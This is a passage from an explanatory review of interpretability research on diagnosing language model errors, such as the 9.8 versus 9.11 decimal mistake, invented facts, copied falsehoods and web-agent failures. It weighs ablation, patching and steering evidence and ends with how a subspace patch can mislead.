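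Five hundred neurons is also a lot. By comparison, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traced addition in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Setting them to zero cut accuracy from about 95% to 23.6%, a figure also given in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). When the researchers kept those 28 and zeroed all the other neurons in the layer, the model still got 86% right. The 28 neurons also mattered when the researchers rephrased the questions. Two of the researchers behind Monitor later helped develop a more precise way of tracing circuits through neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects. If the decimals error could be traced to a set that small, it would be much easier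 to check what each neuron does.

The ablation gives fair evidence that some of the 500 neurons contribute to the errors, but weaker evidence that they do so because they represent Bible verses. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the lab's founders, described the result more strongly in the abstract of a 2024 workshop talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, presenting Monitor as a way to understand "why language models often say that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11".

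The method has produced a similar diagnosis in another case. A reader commented on Transluce's launch letter that they had asked Llama how many times the letter r occurs in "berry", and it answered zero. Monitor showed clusters related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama answered two. The reader described only this one prompt and mentioned no control.

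### Prompt format and attention in layer 10

Ten months later, Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, offered a second diagnosis, which did not involve Bible verses. Sandoval argued that the error depends on the format of the prompt, and asked Llama which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11, in three formats. The first put "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it. The second used the model's official chat template, which surrounds the question with special markers. The third added only the word "Answer:" after the question. Llama was always wrong in the Q&A format and always right in the third. For the chat template, the paper gives an error rate of 95% in some places and 100% in others.

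This is an input counterfactual that leaves the numbers alone. If it holds up, the numbers can't be the whole cause.

Sandoval then looked for where in the model the format has its effect. Copying all of a layer's activations from the simple prompt into the Q&A prompt produced gibberish. Copying only the contribution of the attention heads gave the right answer in layer 10, but not in layer 9 or 11. The reverse transplant, from the Q&A prompt into the simple one, caused the error. On the face of it, attention in layer 10 is both necessary and sufficient for the mistake. Sandoval also reported that transplanting any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads was enough, while seven were too few and odd-numbered heads never worked.

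The 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, with a confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%, provide about as much evidence as a single success. Sandoval ran the model at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time, apart from rare numerical quirks. The confidence interval doesn't measure how often the repair would work on other questions.

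Other questions are where the evidence is thinnest. Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers.

| Pair | Simple format | Q&A format | Did the transplant repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Correct | Wrong | Yes |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | Correct | Nothing to repair |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Correct | Correct | Nothing to repair |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | Correct | Nothing to repair |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | No |

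Only two of the five pairs showed the error, and the transplant repaired one of them, although the paper's text gives a success rate of 80%, or four pairs out of five. The failure on 10.9 and 10.11 is not strong evidence against the diagnosis, because the simple format gave no clearly correct answer for the transplant to carry over. The repair therefore had a fair test on only one pair.

The table is also some evidence against the Bible-verse diagnosis. A model that treats decimals as verses or dates should get 8.12 and 8.7 wrong too, because 8:12 is a later verse than 8:7 and 12 August is a later date than 7 August. But the model got that pair right, and both of its wrong answers were on the only pairs with a number ending in .11. Five pairs are too few to conclude much, but they suggest that something about .11 matters.

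Sandoval first suspected that the format's tokens, such as the template's markers, were taking up too much of the model's attention. These tokens accounted for 75.6% of layer 10's attention output in the failing format and 59.4% in the working one. The difference made the diagnosis plausible, but the error persisted when Sandoval set the share to various levels between 40% and 60%. Lowering the share was therefore not enough to fix the answer, and the high share may have been only a symptom of the format.

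The claims about even-numbered heads are harder to accept. The introduction says that the repair needs all 32 heads and that no subset achieves even partial success, but a few lines later it says that eight heads are enough. One figure's caption reports 100% success for each even-numbered head used alone, but a table reports 0% for single heads. Sandoval says that the tests covered every combination of up to 16 even heads and every combination of up to 16 odd heads, with 50 trials each, which comes to about 6.5 million runs. The paper reports a total computing time of four to five hours on one graphics chip, working on one prompt at a time. That would require more than 360 runs a second, far more than a model of this size can complete on such a chip.

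It is also hard to see why training would divide the heads by whether their numbers are odd or even. The numbers are just labels, and swapping heads 0 and 1, along with their weights, would leave the model's computation unchanged.

More worryingly, an appendix contradicts the basic claim that the Q&A format always fails. Its example of the "simple" prompt, which is supposed to reliably produce the right answer, is in the Q&A format. This may be a writing error, but the rest of the diagnosis depends on which format fails, so someone would need to rerun the code to be sure. Another appendix lists error rates for six models, each reportedly run ten times, but several of the rates are 95%, 85% or 25%, which ten runs can't produce.

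It is also unclear what Sandoval transplanted. Sandoval sometimes describes copying the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and sometimes the attention output, which is the information that results. Copying the output transfers much more information. The prompts also have different lengths, and Sandoval patched only the positions they share. Because the Q&A prompt begins with an extra "Q:", the same position holds different words in the two prompts. The earlier example with the Louvre and the Colosseum avoids this problem by using prompts that match except for the landmark.

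NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, a notice from Sandoval's university, presents the finding as settled and says accuracy improved by 60%. That number seems to come from a different result, that the repair worked only if Sandoval replaced at least 60% of the attention pattern.

No independent replication of either diagnosis seems to have appeared. Sandoval came closest, using Monitor's code to look for neurons that fire on "9.11" and comparing their activity in the simple format and the chat template. The most active of the ten neurons listed had a value of 1.68 in the simple format and 1.80 in the chat template, and most of the others differed by less than 0.1. If the verse neurons behave like these ten, the format doesn't cause the error by activating them. But ten neurons are a small sample of the 500 in the other study, and Sandoval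 doesn't say which of them respond to verses.

Sandoval also tried steering eight neurons that were more active in the failing format towards their values in the working one, but that never fixed the answer. Sandoval took this as evidence that the same neurons are needed for both right and wrong answers. A simpler explanation is that the neurons' values were so similar in the two formats that the steering changed almost nothing.

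### Comparing 11 with 8

A third possible explanation is that the model compares the digits after the point as whole numbers, and 11 is larger than 8. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the error to how models split text into tokens. The number 9.11 often becomes "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9", and the model compares the last tokens.

Some models write out this reasoning. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B compares 9.11 and 9.8. It correctly finds that the whole-number parts are equal, then argues that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. The example shows that the whole-number mistake occurs, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its internal computation, and Llama's error may have a different cause.

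Sandoval cites a related account of how models represent numbers. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, noticed that when Llama 3 8B gets a sum wrong, it usually gets only one digit wrong. For a sum of 833, it is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. They suspected that the model stores each digit separately rather than the value of the whole number.

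To test this, they trained probes, which are simple models that read information from activations. The probe for each digit was trained to find a circle in the activations with the values 0 to 9 arranged around it, like hours on a clock. These probes recovered all the digits of a number in up to 91% of cases. A probe trained to read the whole number at once succeeded less than 1% of the time.

Levy and Geva then gave the model prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally completes with the same number, and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the 7, for example, should turn it into a 2 and make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing, and came close in about half. So the circles affect the output, although the low rate of exact successes suggests that the model also stores the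 number in some other way.

Levy and Geva's work doesn't explain the decimals error by itself, since it covered only whole numbers and left fractions to future research. More importantly, storing digits separately could lead to either answer. A model that starts at the decimal point and compares one digit at a time would compare 8 with 1 and correctly choose 9.8. A model would go wrong only if it lined the digits up from the right, as one does with whole numbers, so that 11 has a ten and 8 has none. That is plausible for Llama, which has a single token for "11", but it is an extra assumption that nobody seems to have tested. There is also some evidence against it. Llama got three of Sandoval's five pairs right in the Q&A format, even though the smaller decimal in every pair has the larger whole number after the point.

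Another possibility is that the model makes the right comparison internally and then fails to use it. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 55% correctly, hardly better than chance, but a probe could read the right answer from its activations 95% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the model may not use the information a probe finds. If the same holds for 9.8 and 9.11, the verse neurons or the format might interfere with an answer the model has already worked out.

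Yuchi and colleagues also mention in a footnote that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. Their main prompt used "Q:" and "A:" too, so this result is hard to reconcile with a model that always fails in the Q&A format. The results may differ because their prompt included a worked example, or because they didn't test misleading pairs like 9.8 and 9.11.

According to *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a language model compares two numbers in two stages. Some neurons first compare them within limited ranges, and later neurons combine these partial results. The researchers could alter the model's answer by changing the combined result. In the layer they examined, only one attention head had a clear causal role, rather than a group of interchangeable even-numbered heads. Running the same analysis on 9.8 and 9.11 would show whether the combined result is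 already wrong or whether something overrides it later.

### Prompt edits that would separate the explanations

Teachers face a similar problem with children who choose 9.11. *A Case Study in Knowledge Discovery and Elicitation* (2013) describes the Decimal Comparison Test, in which pupils choose the larger number in each of 24 pairs. The pattern of right and wrong answers shows whether a pupil thinks that longer decimals are larger, that shorter ones are, or neither. For example, a child who treats the digits after the point as a whole number will correctly choose 9.5 over 9.03, because 5 is larger than 3, while a child who goes only by length will choose 9.03.

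Researchers could test Llama in the same way, without access to its activations. The table below starts from the Q&A-format question about 9.8 and 9.11, which Sandoval reports that Llama gets wrong, and gives each explanation's simplest prediction.

| Edit to the prompt | Verses and dates | Format | Comparing 11 with 8 | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write 9.8 as 9.80 | Error goes | Error stays | Error goes | Not on Llama, as far as is known |
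| Add a unit: 9.8 kg or 9.11 kg | Error goes | Error stays | Error stays | Not known |
| Say that these are decimal numbers | Error goes | Error stays | Error may go | Something similar on ChatGPT and Kimi: error went |
| Switch to the simple format | Error stays | Error goes | Error stays | Yes, by Sandoval: error went |
| Use 8.7 and 8.12 | Error stays | Error stays | Error stays | Yes, by Sandoval: error went |
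| Use 512.8 and 512.79 | Error goes | Error stays | Error stays | Not known |
| Control: swap the order of the numbers | Error stays | Error stays | Error stays | Not known |

Changing 9.8 to 9.80 can't show whether the model reads the numbers as Bible verses or compares the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers. Verse 80 would come after verse 11, and 80 is larger than 11, so both explanations predict a correct answer. With 512.8 and 512.79, only the whole-number explanation predicts an error, because 79 is larger than 8 but no book of the Bible has 512 chapters and neither number looks like a date. Kilograms are a better unit than dollars because people normally write prices with two decimal places, and a price of $9.8 might prompt the model to add the missing zero.

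The control matters because some models favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Yuchi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always answered with the second number, whatever the numbers were. In the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the wrong answer comes second.

People have tried some of these edits on other models. TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) reports that ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Kimi both corrected their answers when users added "in terms of numerical value". This fits the idea that the models had interpreted the numbers as something else. But the users added the phrase after a wrong answer, and a follow-up question can itself prompt a model to change its answer. A matched control would be a follow-up that doesn't mention numerical value, such as "Please answer again".

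The evidence that adding a zero helps is only indirect. In an example from *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), a small reasoning model compares 8.11 with 8.9, rewrites 8.9 as 8.90 and then answers correctly. Nobody ran the model with that step removed, so it might have answered correctly without the zero.

Context still affects newer models, though in the opposite direction. In a small test, Liang's *9.9 vs 9.11* (2025) found that all the models treated the numbers as decimals when asked which is bigger. When asked which software version is bigger, Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose 9.9, although version 9.11 comes later. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11 but explained its choice as if the number were a decimal. Trying the version wording on the old Llama would be informative, because its usual answer would then be correct.

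Other edits fix the error but don't help explain it. In *Order Matters in Hallucination*, Xie (2024) noticed that models which got the comparison wrong always gave their answer first and then defended it. Claude answered correctly when asked normally but incorrectly when told to answer before reasoning. All three explanations are compatible with this, since a model that reasons first has more chances to correct a false start, whatever caused it. Reasoning first doesn't always help, as the Qwen example shows.

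If an edit removes the error, researchers still need to check that it made the verse neurons less active, as with the date feature in the invented example.

The verse and format diagnoses could also both be right. The format might change how strongly the verse neurons affect the answer, even if their activity hardly differs between formats. One could test this by ablating those neurons in both formats, on number pairs that weren't used to find them. If Llama still fails in the Q&A format, the format causes the error in some other way. If the failures disappear, the format probably acts through the verse neurons, provided that ablating equally active neurons with an unrelated meaning doesn't have the same effect.

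## Interventions on the circuits behind language model errors

A circuit diagnosis tries to describe the whole path from the prompt to the error: which features the prompt activates, which other features those activate or suppress, and how the last of them lead to the wrong answer. Neither of the two diagnoses of the decimals error does this. A circuit diagnosis makes more claims than a diagnosis based on a single feature, so there is more to test and more that can turn out wrong.

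### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's researchers draw these paths as attribution graphs. Each node is a feature, or a group of similar features, that is active on one particular prompt. Each arrow is an estimate of how much one node raised or lowered the activity of another. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the Dallas circuit this way, made each graph in four steps:

1. Train a second network, similar to an SAE, to imitate the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features.
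2. Run this network on the prompt. Add correction terms where its activations differ from the model's, and copy the model's attention patterns.
3. Estimate how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, and drop those that contributed little.
4. Label the remaining features, and group similar ones by hand.

Because the researchers copy the attention patterns, a graph can't show why the model attends to one part of the prompt and not another. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph led back to features active on option B but didn't show how the model identified B as correct.

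Lindsey and colleagues judged that the method gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are the successful ones, and even in those, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model does.

Lindsey and colleagues test a graph by strengthening or suppressing a group of features in the model itself and checking whether other features and the answer change as predicted. They chose the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. Some of the checks are guaranteed to pass, however, because the procedure fixes activations up to a chosen layer, and before that layer the features are certain to change in the way the graph's direct arrows predict. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

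Anthropic has also tested many of the arrows in its graphs. The estimated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Predictions of a change's effects were fairly good a few layers later but much worse many layers later, so long chains in a graph have weaker support than short ones.

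### Familiar names and invented facts

The best-known diagnosis from this work concerns invented facts. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it answered that it had no record of such a person. In the graph, "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question, and features for unfamiliar names increase their activity. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

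This suggests how a model could invent a fact. If the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact, the known-answer features may suppress the refusal anyway, and the model then guesses. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write, but it declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study.

| Question about | Usual answer | Intervention | Result |
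|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Declines | Strengthen known-answer features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthen known-answer features | Makes up an answer |
| Michael Jordan | Basketball | Suppress known-answer features | Sometimes gives a word like "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan | Basketball | Strengthen unfamiliar-name features | Doesn't decline |
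| Andrej Karpathy | Names the wrong paper | Suppress known-answer features | Eventually declines |

The results for Batkin and Batson are good evidence that known-answer features can cause the model to make things up. Only the Karpathy experiment tests an error the model was already making. The researchers found the known-answer features using the question about Jordan, so Batson and Karpathy were new cases, but two people are a very small sample.

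The strength of the interventions is a bigger problem. Lindsey and colleagues describe it as quite high compared with the features' normal activity, and conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. In the Karpathy prompt, the known-answer features were only weakly active, yet the researchers had to suppress them substantially before the model declined to answer. They usually suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which goes further than ablation. Suppression this strong could make the model decline even if the features' ordinary activity had little to do with the wrong answer.

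The attempt to make the model decline the question about Jordan may have failed because the Jordan features, which were still active, outweighed the unfamiliar-name features. That would fit the graph, but nobody predicted it.

A larger test could use questions about many researchers of varying fame and check whether known-answer activity predicts which ones the model answers with made-up information. Changing unrelated features equally strongly would also help show whether any strong disturbance has similar effects.

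### A circuit that predicted a new error

Understanding a circuit can also suggest errors that nobody has seen yet. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They described a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that John's name appears twice, others use this to turn the model's attention away from John, and a third group copies the remaining name.

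If the circuit works by avoiding the repeated name, repeating Mary's name as well as John's should cause errors. The researchers tested this by adding a sentence that repeated her name, such as one about Mary having a good day. GPT-2 then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7% without the added sentence. As a control, they added the same kind of sentence about John, and the error rate was 0.4%.

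This is one of the cleaner tests of a circuit because the researchers derived the prediction from the model's internals, tested it on new prompts, and used a control that rules out the extra sentence itself as the cause. But GPT-2 still got more than three quarters of the altered prompts right, so it must have other ways of telling the names apart. As with the baseball pasted beside the whale, the edit added a cause of error that ordinary prompts lack, so it can't explain the 0.7% error rate on those prompts.

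### From GPT-2 to Llama

A circuit found in GPT-2 may not exist in a newer model. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeats a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues of how models respond to prompts containing a falsehood. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall the fact and answer "Apple", or copy the prompt and answer "Google". Copying is arguably the right response to "Redefine", but the test still shows whether the model's tendency to recall or to copy is stronger.

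Ortu and colleagues found two attention heads in GPT-2 small that attend to the false word and make the model less likely to output it. Both papers call their intervention ablation, although it multiplies these heads' attention to the false word by five. In the replication, this raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%, close to the original result.

The same approach did much less in Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues looked for the heads that mattered most, then tried both disabling the main copying head and boosting two heads that favoured the fact. Factual answers rose only from 15% to 22%. Either Llama spreads this work over more components, or the method for finding heads missed the right ones. That method reads predictions from the model's middle layers, and the researchers note that it may be unreliable in larger models.

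Even in GPT-2, the effect depended heavily on the prompt. Replacing "Redefine" with "Review" reduced the share of factual answers after the intervention to 31%, while "Validate" raised it to 50%. The subject mattered even more. After the intervention, factual answers outnumbered copied ones only for prompts about cars, computers or telecommunications. Over half of the original prompts were about cars or computers, and many of the product names, like "Honda Aviator", included the right answer. The effect was even weaker on a second dataset, which yielded only 228 usable prompts.

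Rewording the prompt was as effective as changing the attention heads. When the second sentence became a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 gave the factual answer about half the time without any intervention. The two sets of prompts weren't identical, but the result supports the simple explanation that GPT-2 mostly copies because the prompt repeats a sentence and leaves it unfinished.

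Boosting the heads on these questions seemed to raise the share of factual answers to 94%, but that percentage excludes more than 1,300 prompts on which the model gave neither the factual answer nor the copied one. Across all 4,329 prompts, the share is 64%, so the intervention prevents copying more reliably than it restores the factual answer.

### Maths problems that fail after rewording

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) started from errors in *Fragile Reasoning*, whereas researchers in the studies described so far usually built a prompt around a mechanism they wanted to examine. They reworded 677 school maths problems without affecting the right answers, by changing either the names of the people or the format of the numbers (for instance, from "$5" to "5 dollars"). They then counted how often a model solved the original problem but not the reworded one.

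To find where each failure arose, they copied activations from the original problem into the reworded one, one layer at a time, at the tokens that differed. They did this for 60 failures per model, sorted the models into three types by the results, and then tried to repair the failures.

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the original but not the reworded problem | 33.5% | 45.1% | 28.8% |
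| Failures that patching corrected | 43 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Proposed type of failure | Localised | Distributed | Entangled |
| Failures that steering corrected | 12.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| Failures that retraining a few layers corrected | 11.3% | 4.9% | 7.2% |

A failure is "localised" if changing one layer usually fixes it. The other two types are hard to fix by patching, and they differ in whether attention or the neuron layers seem more responsible.

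As the researchers predicted, Llama, the model with localised failures, was the easiest to repair. But with only one model per failure type, Llama had a one-in-three chance of ranking first even if failure type had no effect on ease of repair. The three models also differ in many other ways. It would be more convincing to show that localised failures are easier to repair than distributed ones within the same model.

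Another result is hard to reconcile with the types. Zeroing the neurons of a single layer corrected 29 of the 60 failures in Qwen, where patching corrected none, so those 29 don't look very entangled. However, the researchers counted a failure as fixed if zeroing any one of the model's 28 layers worked, and with that many attempts some will succeed by chance. Zeroing the same layers on unrelated problems that the model gets wrong would show how many fixes to expect by chance.

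The patching results may also reflect how the prompts' tokens line up, a problem that affected Sandoval's test on decimals too. "$5" and "5 dollars" can have different numbers of tokens, and the mismatch could be worse for some models than others because their tokenizers differ.

Llama's failures were much easier to patch (72%) than to repair by steering (12%). Patching uses activations from a run in which the model solved the same problem, while steering applies one average correction to every problem, without information about the answer. Han and colleagues don't mention testing the repairs on a separate set of problems, so the rate for new problems may be even lower than 12%.

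### Web agents that choose missing buttons

An agent is a language model that carries out a task, such as finding a car on a website, over many steps. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B a list of the available actions at each step. Nearly a third of its 2,071 choices weren't on the list. A common error was trying to use a search box that the page didn't have, which suggests the model was following a plan that didn't fit the site.

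The researchers trained a probe to predict these errors from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On website tasks kept out of training, it scored an error higher than a valid action 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then used a similar probe's direction to steer the model as it began to name its target. This removed up to 85% of the errors and turned 7% of the valid actions into errors. If those rates held for all the actions, the error rate would fall from about 33% to 10%. The agent may not have completed more tasks, however, because a valid action isn't always useful.

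Steering was much less effective when the researchers changed the list of actions from JSON to a plain numbered list. A direction that represented only "this action doesn't exist" should have kept working, so the probe had probably also learned something about the format.

Attempts to trace the errors to particular components did worse. The best combination strengthened all the attention heads in one layer and weakened the neurons in three layers, which fixed 8.9% of the errors and broke 2.4% of the valid actions. Amplifying a single layer of neurons tenfold did cause errors, but the model produced near-gibberish instead of plausible names for missing search boxes. An intervention that makes a model fail is weak evidence about an existing failure unless the two failures look alike.

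The researchers also tried to find which part of the prompt was responsible. Adding random noise to the model's representation of the action list cut the probability of "Search" to 0.33, compared with 0.67 when they added it to the task description. So the list matters, but this result doesn't show which feature of the list leads to an error. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its history when the list was noisy, which makes the list and the history a natural example of an OR gate.

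Testing an edited input was no easier. When the researchers deleted the action the model had chosen, the model named a missing action in only 38% of cases. From then on, the two runs visited different pages and could no longer be compared. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that they can detect the failure and steer the model away from it, but cannot explain it.

### Edits that imitate a change of prompt

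*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that makes long answers easier to compare. The researchers asked two models to judge whether the author of an online post had behaved badly. In half the prompts, the user added "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." This suggestion lowered Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% and a DeepSeek model's from 72.3% to 62.5%. The models seldom mentioned the suggestion in their reasoning. A search of 500 responses from each found 4 mentions by Gemma and 113 by DeepSeek.

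Two responses to the same post can differ throughout, which makes it hard to see what the suggestion changed. The researchers therefore kept a response fixed and, at each word, calculated the model's probabilities for the next word with and without the suggestion. They then trained a small network to edit the activations halfway through the model so that the model's predictions without the suggestion matched those with it, and vice versa.

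They scored the edits by how much of the difference they removed:

recovery = 1 − (difference remaining after the edit ÷ original difference)

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For DeepSeek, the edits recovered 47.8% of the change in predictions. When the researchers trained the network to copy the activations themselves, it matched the activations better but recovered only 20.4%. For Gemma, copying the activations could move the predictions in the wrong direction.

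The researchers used these trained edits only to choose where to look. The edits don't show how the model itself works, because the network may have learned a different way to produce the same behaviour. The most important edits were often at line breaks, indents and punctuation, or in the question "Is the author in the wrong?", and less often at words central to the reasoning.

To test this on the unedited model, they patched activations between the two prompts at those positions. Patching both groups recovered 16.2% of the difference in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. This was 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens did. They tested on posts they had not used to train the network or choose its final version.

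A fair test therefore supports the diagnosis that part of the influence passes through these tokens, but more than four fifths of the influence is still unexplained. The recovery figures measure changes in the wording of a response, not the share of wrong judgements that patching would correct. Im and colleagues give examples of shifts in wording, such as "guilt" becoming more likely than "suspicious", and report that the final answer sometimes changes too.

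### Agents that propose and test explanations

Most of these diagnoses took researchers a lot of work to form and test. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had agents do both. Their system, HyVE, studies one component of a circuit at a time. It records the component's activity, forms a hypothesis about what the component does, and writes code for an ablation or patching experiment to test it. If the experiment refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times.

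The researchers ran HyVE on 84 small models trained to carry out known programs, so the role of each of their 163 components was known. These components produce correct behaviour, but a diagnosis of a failure would need the same kind of test.

| Model running HyVE | Component type correct | Whole task described correctly | Code that ran without error | Quality of test plans (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
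| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

There were five component types, and always guessing the most common one would score 44%. Claude's hypotheses passed HyVE's own tests most often. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but so much of its code failed that it had the lowest pass rate of the three commercial models. A pass rate alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation is right, because it rises when the code works and when the tests are too easy. In one typical weak plan, the agent proposed that an attention head calculates a running fraction, but tested only whether ablating the head changed the output.

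Without the testing step, the share of correct component types fell by four to seven percentage points for the three commercial models, but not for Qwen. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It changed the model's activations in only 15 tasks, relied on observation in 12, and never loaded the model in the other 4. Yet it described the tasks as accurately as HyVE did, so a correct description of a model's behaviour doesn't show that anyone has tested the mechanism.

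The researchers also tried HyVE on ten components of Llama-3-8B that earlier work had linked to adding three numbers. Claude explained eight correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook activity that merely accompanied the answer for a cause of it.

One of Claude's successes shows why a second attempt is worthwhile. Claude first proposed that a certain attention head was a main carrier of the third number. Ablating the head had no effect, so it rejected the idea. It then proposed that the head was a backup, and tested this by ablating it together with two others. Accuracy fell further than when only the other two were ablated, as expected if the head was a backup.

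### Survival by study

Wang et al. and Im et al. compared their edits with matched controls. For the other studies, the last column mainly shows how large the effects were. Even a large effect can be misleading, because patching can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, and two different circuits can fit the same results.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Tested on held-out inputs? | Result |
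|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues: invented facts | Prompts and activations | Two new names | Mostly as predicted, but only with strong interventions |
| Wang and colleagues: repeated names | Activations to find the circuit, prompts to test it | Yes | Survived: 23.4% errors, against 0.4% for the control |
| Dotsinski and colleagues: copied falsehoods | Prompts and activations | A small second dataset, for GPT-2 only | Factual answers rose from 5% to 46% in GPT-2 and from 15% to 22% in Llama |
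| Han and colleagues: reworded maths | Prompts and activations | None mentioned | Patching fixed 72%, 5% and 0% of failures; steering fixed 12%, 5% and 7% |
| Aghzal and colleagues: missing web elements | Mainly activations | Yes, for the probe | Steering fixed up to 85% in one format; changes to components fixed at most 8.9% |
| Im and colleagues: user's suggestion | Prompts and activations | Yes | Survived, but explains only 16–19% of the effect |
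| Khan and colleagues: roles of components | Activations | Known circuits, new to the agents | Up to 79% of component types correct |

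## How a successful intervention can mislead, and the checks against it

An intervention can change a model's answer as a diagnosis predicts even though the diagnosis is wrong, or leave an error in place even though the diagnosis is right. Researchers have found several ways this can happen, and most have a specific check.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Because features are often directions, researchers may patch one direction in a layer and leave the rest of the layer alone. Some find the direction by training it until patching along it has the intended effect on the answer. The best-known algorithm for this is distributed alignment search (DAS). Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction found this way can change the answer even if the direction plays no part in the model's normal computation.

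For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, a and b. Activation a is 1 for one prompt and −1 for another, but nothing later in the model uses it. Later layers do use b, but b is 0 for both prompts. The layer therefore does not affect how the model's answers to the two prompts differ.

Now patch from the first prompt, (1, 0), into the second, (−1, 0), along the direction halfway between a and b, which is v = (1, 1)/√2:

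1. Measure how far each prompt's activations extend along v. The results are 1/√2 for the first prompt and −1/√2 for the second.
2. Subtract the second from the first, which gives √2.
3. Add that much of v to the second prompt's activations. Since √2 × v = (1, 1), the activations change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1).

The two prompts differ only in a, which has no effect, but the patch turns that difference into a change in b from 0 to 1, so the output changes.

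| What the researcher copies into (−1, 0) | Activations afterwards | Does the output change? |
|---|---|---|
| The direction halfway between a and b | (0, 1) | Yes |
| Only a | (1, 0) | No |
| Only b | (−1, 0) | No |
| The whole layer | (1, 0) | No |

Patching the other way, from the second prompt into the first, gives (0, −1). The effect reverses, as it would for a real cause, so testing both ways doesn't expose the problem, but the last three rows of the table do. If patching one direction in a layer has a large effect but patching the whole layer has none, or if removing the part that later layers can't use eliminates the effect, the patch has probably activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

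Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, on the task where the model completes a sentence about Mary and John with the name that appears only once. They trained two directions to represent which name came first, one in a layer of neurons that contributes little to this task and the other in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

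| What they patched | Neuron layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its unused part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

In the neuron layer, most of the effect came from the unused part of the direction, and patching the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The layer has 3,072 activations but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions can't affect anything later. In the residual stream, removing the part of the direction that the name-copying attention heads can't use hardly changed the effect.

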